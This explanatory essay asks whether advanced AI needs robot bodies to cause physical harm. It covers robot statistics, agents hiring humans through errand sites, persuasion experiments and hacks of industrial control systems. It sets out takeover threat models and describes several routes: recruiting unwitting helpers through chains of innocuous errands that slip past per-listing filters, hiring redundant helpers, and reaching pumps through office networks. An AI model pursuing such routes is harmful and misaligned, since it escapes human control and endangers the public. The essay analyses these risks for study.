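# Does an AI Need Robots to Be Dangerous? Physical Bodies and the Threat Model of Advanced AI

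## Actuators, robots and threat models

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on chips in a data centre, a laptop or a phone. It takes in data and puts out data, and on its own it cannot lift a box or open a valve. People who hear warnings about advanced AI often object that a program without a body cannot hurt anyone. This objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Serious harm requires physical action. Something has to move, break, burn or leak.
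2. An AI without robots cannot bring physical action about.
3. The robots that exist are too few and too clumsy to matter.
4. Therefore advanced AI is not a serious physical danger.

The argument concerns only injury, death and destruction, not fraud, blackmail and other harms that need no physical act. Within that scope, the opening premise is hard to dispute. The claim about AI without robots is much less secure, because it depends on what "bring about" means. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI in robots, come close to endorsing the claim when they write that virtual AI can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". That wording leaves open indirect physical harm. A logistics manager who never enters a warehouse still brings about the movement of the pallets in it. An AI is in much the same position if it sends a work order to a technician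 who complies, or a command to a pump that accepts it.

Someone can believe that AI is harmless without a robot body and still accept evidence that it is highly capable. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and that it can operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. OpenAI announced a successor that November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

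### Terms

Suppose a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, controls a one-armed wheeled robot in a warehouse. A worker types a request for the blue crate at bay four, and the robot fetches it.

An *actuator* is any part or agent that turns a signal into physical movement or change. The robot's wheel motors and gripper are actuators. The worker is also an actuator in this wide sense if she moves a crate because of an instruction on a screen. The objection leaves out this wide sense when it goes from "the AI needs an actuator" to "the AI needs a robot" without explanation.

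A *robot* is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things under software control. *Embodied AI* is an AI system that senses and acts through a robot it controls, as the warehouse model does. *Disembodied AI* acts only through computers and networks. The same language model can be used in either kind of system, depending on what it is connected to. For example, the company could also use its warehouse model to answer customers' emails.

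The literature uses the term "embodied AI" more loosely. Perlo and colleagues place it where two older categories overlap: classical robots, which mostly lack reasoning and autonomy, and AI agents, which mostly lack bodies. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, stretches it to a face-recognition door control, which senses a great deal but moves almost nothing. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, includes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, both of which meet the definition of a robot given above.

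A *threat model*, a term from computer security, describes who might cause harm, what they can reach, what they can do with it, and how someone could notice and stop them. In the warehouse, the source of harm might be the language model itself, acting on a misread request or on an aim nobody gave it, or an outsider who has broken into the robot's network connection. Either can reach the wheels, the arm and anything near them, and could drop a load on someone or block a fire exit. A supervisor on the floor might see it happen and press the stop button. "It has no body" is only part of a threat model, because it identifies just one thing that the AI cannot reach.

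### From a request to a movement

Several stages lie between the worker's typed sentence and the turning of a wheel, and the AI model usually handles only the upper ones.

The oldest arrangement uses the language model as a *planner*, which turns a request into a list of steps or commands. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this arrangement to SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. Asked to deal with a spill, the model could work out that the robot should first get a rag and then go to the spill, but it could not move the arm. Separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into a path through space, which proved the harder problem.

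A year later Google researchers merged the two jobs in one model, RT-2. They took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 was the first *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and words and outputs robot movements as a string of numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and, according to Williams, could issue only one to three commands a second.

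A gripper position is still not a movement. A *low-level controller* has to work out which joint angles would put the gripper there, a calculation that engineers call inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths *a* and *b* and joint angles *p* and *q*, the gripper sits at

x = a cos(p) + b cos(p + q)
y = a sin(p) + b sin(p + q)

The model supplies x and y, and the controller solves for p and q. The controller then sends current to the motors, and many times a second it reads the actual angles from sensors in the joints and corrects any difference from the target. In a slower loop, a camera shows the model where the arm and the crate have ended up, and the model issues the next position.

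GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not build for robots, fills the same place in this chain as RT-2. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, connected it to a robot arm that costs about $150 and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge several times, using camera images of each attempt to guide the next. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that in such experiments Astra plans and gives the gripper's position, and inverse kinematics works out the joint angles. In tests the article reports, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. In another, an experimenter had it steer a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, and the run lasted five seconds because the model could not compute fast enough.

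Mistakes pass down the chain as easily as instructions do. Li and colleagues describe how a misclassified object leads to faulty reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and finally to a dangerous movement. By default, the controller at the bottom doesn't prevent that movement, because its job is to move the robot to the position it receives, even if a person or object is there.

A model that is very bad at moving a robot's joints may still direct the robot competently if the maker has supplied software for walking and grasping. Tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, support this. When its researchers had language models handle manipulation at a low level, the models completed the full task between 0 and 5.5% of the time. Newer models did better when they could use a ready-made vision-language-action model to control the robot's movements. How dangerous an AI is with a particular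 robot therefore depends a good deal on what software the robot already has.

### Local harm, mass catastrophe and takeover

"Serious physical danger" covers outcomes that require very different things of an AI, so whether it needs robots may depend on the outcome.

*Local harm* is injury or damage in one place, such as a crushed hand or a burnt-out warehouse. A single robot can cause it, however few robots exist in the world, and so can a clumsy one. Perlo and colleagues list possible accidents that include a humanoid setting a full glass on a tilted table and a swarm of machines running people over while trying to free itself from a jam. They also cite reports of more industrial injuries after AI-controlled robots arrived. Size and speed do matter, and Sexton points out that a humanoid, unlike a car, does not weigh thousands of pounds or travel faster than a couple of miles per hour. An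 accident with a humanoid is therefore likely to be less severe, but this does not apply to a factory arm.

*Mass catastrophe* means death or destruction on the scale of a region or the whole world. A large robot army, familiar from films, could cause one. Other disasters, such as epidemics and cascading power failures, can start with a small physical event and spread. The risk of an AI causing one of these depends less on how many robots it has than on whether it can get a person, a networked machine or a robot to carry out the first few physical steps.

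*Takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems hold lasting control that people cannot reverse. It requires much more than a single destructive act, because the computers that run the AI need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips for as long as that control lasts. Either people keep supplying these things, willingly or under pressure, or the AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it and its machines could maintain themselves and grow without human labour. Self-sufficiency would take very large numbers of capable robots, so the premise that robots are few and clumsy matters here, and the number of robots needs careful examination.

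### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (24 September 2026). That was 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these machines are arms and gantries that repeat a programmed motion behind a fence or on a line. They are strong and precise, but they cannot walk to the next building to repair a transformer. Warehouses hold many more robots, and in a May 2025 memo Sexton put the number at Amazon alone at more than 750,000.

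Humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people and could in principle use tools and buildings made for them, are far rarer. Makers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Shipments then rose steeply, to over 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Together, these shipments total over 50,000, or about one humanoid for every hundred industrial robots.

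These totals are uncertain. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the rival firm IDC attributed more than 19,000 to China, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 24,000 or 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts presumably differ because the organizations disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid or as a shipment. Even the highest figure is small compared with the 5 million industrial robots.

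How buyers use humanoids is perhaps more informative than how many they buy. In April 2026 IDC (2026) found more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in manufacturing and logistics. Counterpoint Research's figures for the first half of the year put manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing at 5%, together about 4,000 machines. Entertainment, performance, data production and research still accounted for over 60%. DIGITIMES names shops, theme parks and public places as the main sources of growth in the third quarter. Greeting visitors at a theme park shows that a humanoid can stay upright among people, but not that it can do a maintenance engineer's job.

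### What robots can do reliably

In May 2025 Sexton wrote that humanoids "walk slowly and awkwardly". Later that year, Perlo and colleagues mentioned robots that had finished half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context. Locomotion has improved quickly. Hand skills are weaker, and the more detailed measurements of them come from robot arms at workbenches, not from humanoids.

One of the more demanding tests is Ember-0, from the robotics company XDOF. It has 16 tasks, which include handling tools and cloth and reaching for hidden objects. Two-armed robots attempt each task 30 times, and people label the slips and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts in November 2026, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid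 attempts. XDOF expects models to score near the maximum soon.

A 41% success rate is too low for maintenance work. No plant manager would hand maintenance over to a machine that fails more often than not, and an AI that depended on such machines to keep its power supply running would not last. The same rate may be enough for a single harmful act, particularly if nobody notices the failures. Success rates also vary enormously with the task. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6% on Ember-0 but had scored 95% with the block and bowl. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, as writing that putting the model into his laboratory's robot framework took all the benchmarks to about 99% overnight.

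Roboticists disagree about how long the remaining limits will last. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told audiences in October that robots might tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that the next generation of GPT models might solve embodied AI outright, as 徐 reports. Wang's company sells humanoids, and his forecast implies that they cannot yet reliably tidy a room. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton whom Williams interviewed, doubts that Astra will take over robotics. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller model of its own for when the internet connection fails.

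## Whether an AI can get people to act for it

People are the actuators an AI can reach most easily. They can do what the robots in XDOF's tests mostly fail at, such as handling tools and finding hidden objects, and many already follow instructions on a screen for pay. If an AI can get people to act for it, it does not need robots to cause physical action. How much harm it could do this way depends on what people will do for it, and for how long.

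A *paid errand* is one small task that looks ordinary, such as delivering a parcel, and the helper only has to agree once. In a *chain of errands*, several helpers each do an ordinary-looking part of a larger project without knowing what it is. They don't need to be loyal to the project, but their parts have to fit together. A *conspiracy* needs people who know roughly what they are working towards and keep at it in secret for months or years.

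### The argument that people are enough

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether those systems would succeed. He leaves aside why they would have that aim. He assumes the systems can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but not that they are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

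The danger comes from numbers. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky relies on a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which puts the training of a human-level AI at roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations and the running of one copy at roughly 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that the same computing power could run for a year is

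10^30 / (10^14 × 3 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million

Karnofsky describes several hundred million copies of an AI, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as engineers, scientists or traders, spend it on more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours, on another planet. He argues that we would worry if those humans were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone. He expects the AIs to recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and acquire property where copies of the AIs could run out of reach of anyone who wanted to switch them off. Because the legal owner would be a person, the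 authorities would find it hard to detect the danger and respond.

Having many copies of an AI clearly helps with research, trading and hacking, which need only computers, but less clearly with recruitment. A hundred million copies can approach a hundred million people at once, but they cannot make those people agree. Karnofsky says his account of how the AIs would acquire allies and property is speculative.

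Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this question in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that can talk to users or use the internet could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask for their help. They point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users, large numbers of them demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite two cases of AI models bringing people together in person. In one, the models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, a model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They suggest that a superintelligent AI might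 need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

The parade shows that false information can get a crowd to act, but the crowd had no reason to refuse. GPT-4o's users campaigned openly for a product they liked and sacrificed little to do it. Of these examples, the imprisoned crime boss comes closest to what an AI would need, since his subordinates break the law for him over years. But he usually recruited them and gave them reasons to fear him before he went to prison.

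A forum post, *Memetic Judo #2*, compares an AI to a dictator, who could not invade another country on his own. The comparison is fair in that both need other people to act for them, but it doesn't explain where an AI would get the army, police and payroll that make people obey a dictator. The post's list of possible helpers is more useful because it includes several who wouldn't have to be loyal to the AI: people who don't know they are working for it, people it blackmails, and people who already want to do harm.

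### The objection from loyalty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that arguments of this kind misunderstand persuasion. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2023, he uses the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new weapon. To get one built, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a new weapon would also need a great deal of help and would struggle to keep control of the result.

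Lee doubts that an AI could get the human help it would need. People trust old friends more than strangers, and a conversation in person tends to persuade better than a phone call or an email. An AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone in person. It might trick some gullible people into sending money or confidential information, but Lee argues that it would need co-conspirators who would help for months or years and hide this from their families. He finds it hard to imagine how an AI could inspire such loyalty in a significant number of people.

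Lee concedes that an AI could conceivably trick someone into synthesising a virus in an existing laboratory, but he replies that the AI would still need people afterwards to keep its data centres running. That gives a self-interested AI a reason not to try, but it doesn't make the attack impossible, and a person misusing an AI might not care what happened to the data centres. Lee's point about loyalty therefore applies to large, secret, long-running projects, including most routes to a takeover, but it does not rule out a catastrophe that begins with one deceived technician. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could divide a dangerous project into tasks small enough to give to strangers and, where it could not, whether it could keep people loyal.

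### Paid errands

AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, can already advertise for human help. A website called RentAHuman opened for this purpose in February 2026. An agent can search for workers there, post a task and arrange payment through software. The site was still operating in December 2026 and advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

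The early publicity exaggerated how much hiring was going on. In February the researcher Christopher Helm downloaded the site's data, which had no password protection, and found no completed bookings and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) reports this in a software vendor's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. The investigation also found strong signs that a person was answering for one widely reported AI employer. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for hire at five dollars an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

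*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the listings, collected on 20 February, and found that about a third had been posted through software channels instead of the ordinary web page. Bursts of postings and templates reused across accounts suggested automation. But people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI chose the tasks. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings at the end of May, nearly all from the same site, and found that 48.5% asked for physical action. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and these came from just 20 display names.

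Both audits cover advertisements rather than completed jobs. In February, 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no filled places. One of the two researchers applied for a small task and did it, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

The more convincing cases of AI agents directing people are mundane. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some, according to WIRED reporting cited in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo,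 2026) reported that Claude had fired a worker for the first time at a San Francisco store where it managed the staff.

People will also do a small thing for an AI without payment if it gives them reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants in an online study received a £1 bonus, chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. A comparison group chatted about something neutral. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the comparison group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

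This result counts against Lee's view that a stranger can achieve little by text, at least for an act that costs pennies and takes seconds. But the fundraisers were also strangers, so the experiment does not compare an AI with a friend.

An AI can already get a person to deliver beer or serve coffee, so it is false as a general claim that an AI needs robots to act in the physical world. It is less clear how much harm such errands could do in total.

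### Chains whose purpose no helper sees

The allies in Karnofsky's account know that they are renting premises and servers for an AI. An AI could also divide much of that work among people who don't know they are working for one. One person could rent a storage unit, another could accept delivery of a computer there, and a third could plug it in and connect it to the internet. Each job is legal and ordinary, and none of these people has to trust or like the client.

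Errand marketplaces suit this kind of arrangement. As Mehta and Deshkumar point out, workers see a description of the task but not the objective behind it. They often can't tell who the client is, either. The site's data recorded the client type as "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a software channel. There were plenty of willing workers, with almost 51,000 applications for the 303 listings.

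Some clients were already using the site for fraud and impersonation, and listings in the abusive categories offered a median of $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site had no such checks. Rules that examine one listing at a time would still pass the listings for the storage unit, the delivery and the internet connection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that filters must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. Doing so would be hard if the client used several names, and harder if it used several websites.

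Strangers are unreliable, and a chain of errands fails if any one errand fails. Suppose a project needs ten errands and each helper does the job properly 80% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the AI hires two people separately for each errand and needs only one of them to deliver, each errand fails 4% of the time, and the project's chance of success rises to 0.96^10, or about 66%. With three people per errand, it rises to about 92%.

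This calculation assumes that helpers fail independently and that a duplicated errand does no damage, which will not be true of every project. Each extra helper is also another person who might find the job odd and report it. Still, the calculation suggests that an AI with money could often make up for its helpers' lack of loyalty by hiring more of them than it needs. It could also check their work remotely. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37.1% of the listings included a request for a photograph as proof, and 26.6% included a request for a video.

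Spare helpers are less useful when the work takes skill, as it does in the scenario with a few assistants in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions from an AI can replace training. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

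Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did get somewhat further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI help made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

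Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill was hard to teach through chat in mid-2025. The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and a repeat with current ones might produce a different result. The trial also didn't test what happens when an AI pays or deceives someone who already has the skill, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind and to the case Lee concedes.

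The evidence for harmful chains of tasks is therefore indirect. Willing workers, hidden clients, small payments and remote proof of completion all exist, and AI agents can use them. Neither audit traces a set of listings to a common purpose, and this would be hard to do in such an audit because a well-planned chain would look like unrelated errands.

### Lasting conspiracies

Loyalty over months or years is much harder to study, and experiments on persuasion give only indirect evidence about it. Besides the donation test, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which AI models and people used text to try to change participants' opinions on British policy questions. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than random members of the public. They also beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen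 the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over a group of coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to make little difference.

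People don't usually win one another's loyalty by supplying a lot of information quickly, and the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. However, both results come from single conversations, and a recruiter would stay in touch with people.

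A longer experiment comes nearer to that situation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It opposed each person's view and raised the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

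The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered the subject. Those whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings to raise it heard the arguments more often but were no more persuaded. Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less inclined to keep using it.

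This gives Lee's view some support, since weeks of familiarity gave the chatbot little influence. But Velez and colleagues limited the chatbot to one passing mention in any relevant session, and an AI looking for conspirators would not have to follow that limit. It could speak openly to the few people most likely to agree, and open conversation was the method that worked. However, neither persuasion study asked anyone to break the law or keep a secret, and either is far more to ask of someone than a changed opinion about basic income or a gift of 21 pence.

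Karnofsky's large numbers matter more if the AI can choose whom to approach. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly join a conspiracy against humanity, an AI that proposed it to 100 million people would find a thousand recruits. But more than 99 million people would refuse, and some of them would surely tell the police or a journalist. An AI could reduce this risk by studying people first and sounding them out gradually, as human recruiters do, but that takes time and still leaves evidence.

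Recruits may also give the secret away. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, a group of ten has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through the year undetected, and a group of fifty has about an 8% chance. The 5% is invented, but the pattern supports Lee's view, since a project is less likely to stay secret the more people it needs. The helpers in a chain of errands, by contrast, know too little to give much away.

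GPT-4o's defenders show that people can become attached to an AI that has no body and has never met them, which is a reason not to be too confident in Lee's view of loyalty. Their campaign did not test whether that attachment would survive a request to commit a crime. The experiments do not settle this either, so the case for an AI-led conspiracy still rests mostly on argument.

An AI may be able to get lasting cooperation without a conspiracy. Andon's shop opened in April 2026, and its staff have worked openly under an AI manager for wages. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. One of them told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI*, that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". An AI in that position has little power of its own over the staff, and can direct physical work only until the owner stops or replaces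 it.

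## Machinery that software already controls

A disembodied AI might act through machinery as well as through people. Software has run many pumps, valves, circuit breakers and furnaces for decades. Anton Troynikov, an entrepreneur whom Lee quotes in Understanding AI, describes modern industry as a collection of actuators, from oil refineries to electron microscopes. If an AI could reach a refinery's control computers through a network, it could cause physical action without using anything people would call a robot.

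Human hackers have already caused physical effects several times through software that controls machinery. The best available guide to what an AI might do by the same route is how much damage those hackers did and how quickly the owners recovered.

### From the office network to the pump

An *industrial control system* is the set of computers that run a facility such as a power station, pipeline or factory. At a waterworks, for example, the system might keep the water in a storage tank between two and four metres deep.

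The office network carries email, invoices and maintenance schedules. The control room has its own computers, which show the water level and let operators start a pump or change the limits. Engineers use another computer there to rewrite the plant's control program. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small, rugged computer beside the tank, is wired directly to the level sensor and the pump motor. Many times a second, the PLC reads the level and runs a short program that turns the pump on below two metres and off above four. It normally keeps doing this even if the office network or the control room screens fail.

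Most companies link these layers because managers want production figures and equipment suppliers want to do maintenance remotely. An intruder who gets into the office network can therefore sometimes go further. To do physical damage, the intruder has to find a route into the control network, gain the right to send the PLC commands or a new program, and work out which output drives which pump and which settings would do harm. Even then, the operators could still prevent harm, as could any interlocks, which are devices that physically prevent a dangerous action whatever the software commands. An intruder who gets no further than the office network can steal data or lock the computers, and one who reaches the PLC without understanding the plant may only manage to stop it.

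Real plants are also messier than this one. On the blog PostQuantum, a security consultant who spent ten years leading simulated attacks on critical infrastructure describes finding decades-old firmware, undocumented translations between communication protocols, and engineers who resented security staff. Old firmware makes a plant easier to break into, but missing documentation makes it harder for an intruder, whether an AI or a person, to know what a command will do.

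The physical process sets a time limit as well. If water flows into a tank of floor area *A* at a rate *I* and out at a rate *O*, the level rises at

(I − O) / A

In a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, a surplus of 100 cubic metres an hour raises the water by 20 centimetres an hour. The water would take ten hours to climb from the four-metre limit to a rim at six metres, and someone would probably notice before then. An electricity grid allows less time, because supply and demand have to match from second to second and a fault can spread before an operator can respond.

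### What past attacks did

For his 2023 article, Lee asked a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, which recent hacks of real-world facilities were the most important. The expert named three from the previous 15 years.

Many people attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, to the American or Israeli government. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on portable drives, because the control computers there had no internet connection. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and workers installed replacements within months. The worm's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, including how its machines were arranged, and an outsider could not easily have found this on the internet.

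In December 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut the power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' office networks before they reached the controls and opened circuit breakers remotely. Workers restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

A year later a unit of Russian military intelligence blacked out part of Kyiv, again for hours. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the first known blackout caused by code. In 2015 people had operated the controls, but this time a malicious program, CRASHOVERRIDE, manipulated the power system. The attack did no lasting damage, but it showed that nobody needs to be at the keyboard during an attack if someone has worked out the commands beforehand.

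The expert's third case is Colonial Pipeline, a company that moves petrol from Texas to the south-eastern United States. In 2021 criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Lee, they hit the billing infrastructure. The company, rather than the attackers, shut the pipeline down, and several states briefly ran short of fuel before it restarted some days later.

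The Colonial Pipeline attack showed that breaking into an office network can still give the owner a reason to turn off the pumps, even though it does not give the intruder control of them. An AI that wanted only to interrupt a service could therefore skip the hardest steps, but it could not use this method to make a pump run too fast or a tank overflow.

### The flight grounding of November 2026

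A network fault can have the same effect without any attacker. On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. It attributed the halt to a flood of data that destabilised old air traffic control equipment (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). The equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a rate that an ordinary home computer could produce. The flood disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route control centres.

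The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites, and flights resumed less than five hours after the halt. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the grounding. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who told CBS News that a network update had set off the crash. The FAA was still looking for the root cause when it issued its statement, but had found no sign of a cyberattack.

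About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could track aircraft and talk to pilots. The FAA says in its Q&A page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, that it stopped departures "out of an abundance of caution".

The grounding is evidence that a fault at two sites can disrupt most of a national system when the other sites share the same network. An attacker might therefore not need to break into each control centre separately. But the fault only kept aircraft on the ground. It did not let anyone steer them, and nobody was hurt. For an aircraft at the gate or a pipeline full of petrol, stopping is the safe response to a computer problem, but stopping a hospital's electricity supply is itself harmful.

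### What AI models can break into

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy. This network had stronger security, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

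*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models came up with theories about how the network worked, tested them, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it, all of which was new on the institute's ranges.

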